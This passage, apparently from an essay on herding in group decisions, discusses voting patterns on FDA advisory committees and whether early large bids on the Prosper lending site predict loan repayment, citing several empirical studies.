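| Herd votes, if yes and no are equally likely at first | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Unanimous when voting in turn (simulated) | 25% | 28% |
| Unanimous when voting simultaneously (simulated) | 9% | 11% |

About half of the members take earlier votes into account, but only about 9 percent of votes are herd votes, because members' own information is usually good. A signal points the wrong way only 20 percent of the time, and the estimated densities imply that about a fifth of signals are conclusive. A member with a conclusive signal follows it regardless of how the others have voted.

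The 2018 version reported that 46 percent of members considered earlier votes and that 17 percent of those herded. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent of votes, so the later estimate is not very different.

The simulated committees in the table are unanimous less often than the real ones, partly because the real questions were often easier to agree on. If the initial probability of yes is 80 percent, committees in the Bayesian version are unanimous 43 percent of the time when members vote in turn and 29 percent when they vote simultaneously. That accounts for most of the actual difference.

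Temporary members were more likely to be herd types than regular members (55 percent compared with 38 percent). Patient representatives had the lowest estimated share of herd types, at 32 percent, although this figure is imprecise. Consumer representatives were unusually cautious and voted yes only if they were at least 67 percent sure.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* finds that, on an FDA panel that assessed heart devices between 1997 and 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This seems to contradict herding, but the analysis excludes unanimous votes, which is where successful herding would appear.

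### What does simultaneous voting change?

Simultaneous voting removes the information externality, because each member has to rely on her own signal.

Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting improves committees' advice. They simulate the votes and calculate how often someone who interpreted all of them correctly would reach the right answer. Voting in turn does worse, mainly because a run of members occasionally follows mistaken early votes. The disadvantage is larger if members have poor information, or if herd types forget that earlier members may have been copying.

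These simulations measure accuracy within the model, because the data do not show whether each drug deserved approval. They also assume that the FDA interprets votes correctly. In practice, an official might treat a unanimous vote as equally strong evidence under either procedure, although ten votes cast in turn contain less independent information than ten cast simultaneously.

### Loans that borrowers later repay or default on

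Online lending data include the missing outcome. On Prosper, an American website, borrowers ask for a fixed amount and each lender offers part of it, at least $25. During the period studied, lenders could see who had already bid, how much and when. Prosper set the interest rate before bidding began, so bids did not change the return the way trades change a share's price.

Yao, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Revealed Wisdom of the Crowd*, study 29,900 loans funded by almost 2.5 million bids in 2011 and 2012. The common value is whether the borrower will repay, which lenders do not know when they bid. Yao and colleagues measure it afterwards as the share of the loan the borrower failed to repay.

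They sort bids by size and timing, then use regressions to test which kinds of bid predict repayment, adjusting for what Prosper told lenders about the borrower and the loan. This evidence is reduced-form, since they do not estimate a structural model of how lenders form beliefs, but repayment provides a direct check on whether bids contained information.

A bid is *large* if it exceeds that week's market average by more than three standard deviations. It is *above normal* if it exceeds the amount the lender bids most often. A $100 bid may therefore show confidence if the lender usually bids $25, but not if the lender usually bids $200. Yao and colleagues also separate bids in the first half of the funding period from those in the second.

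The number of bids does not predict repayment. One reason is that the size of a loan is fixed, so a $5,000 loan can have 200 bids of $25 or five of $1,000. Lenders who bid the minimum may be spreading their money across many loans without studying any closely, in which case the number of bids would be a poor measure of what lenders collectively know.

Large bids predict repayment. For a typical loan, losses are lower by 0.61 percent of the loan, or about $33, when there is one more large bid. If that bid is also larger than usual for the lender, losses are lower by 0.84 percent, or $45. These are associations, since a large bid does not itself make a borrower more likely to repay.

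The timing of bids provides some evidence about learning. Above-normal large bids predict repayment when lenders make them early, but late ones do not clearly do so. One would expect this if early bidders rely on their own judgement and some later bidders copy them. Adding the new measures to existing prediction models gives a 21 percent improvement in a standard score of how well the models separate good loans from bad. The measures also help predict loan quality while bidding is still open.

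But Lu, Wei and Chan (2019), in *Information Asymmetry among Investors and Strategic Bidding in Peer-to-Peer Lending*, argue that well-informed lenders may bid early to persuade others, so an early bid may not simply reflect private information. A loan goes ahead only if lenders fund it in full, which gives someone who recognises a good borrower a reason to attract more bids. People in the 1992 models have no such reason to influence those who choose later.

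Repayment records also exist only for loans that lenders funded. If lenders wrongly turned away a good borrower, no record shows the mistake, just as there is no survival record for an organ that every patient refused. Yao and colleagues can therefore test whether bids help distinguish good funded loans from bad ones, but they cannot measure how many good borrowers lenders rejected.
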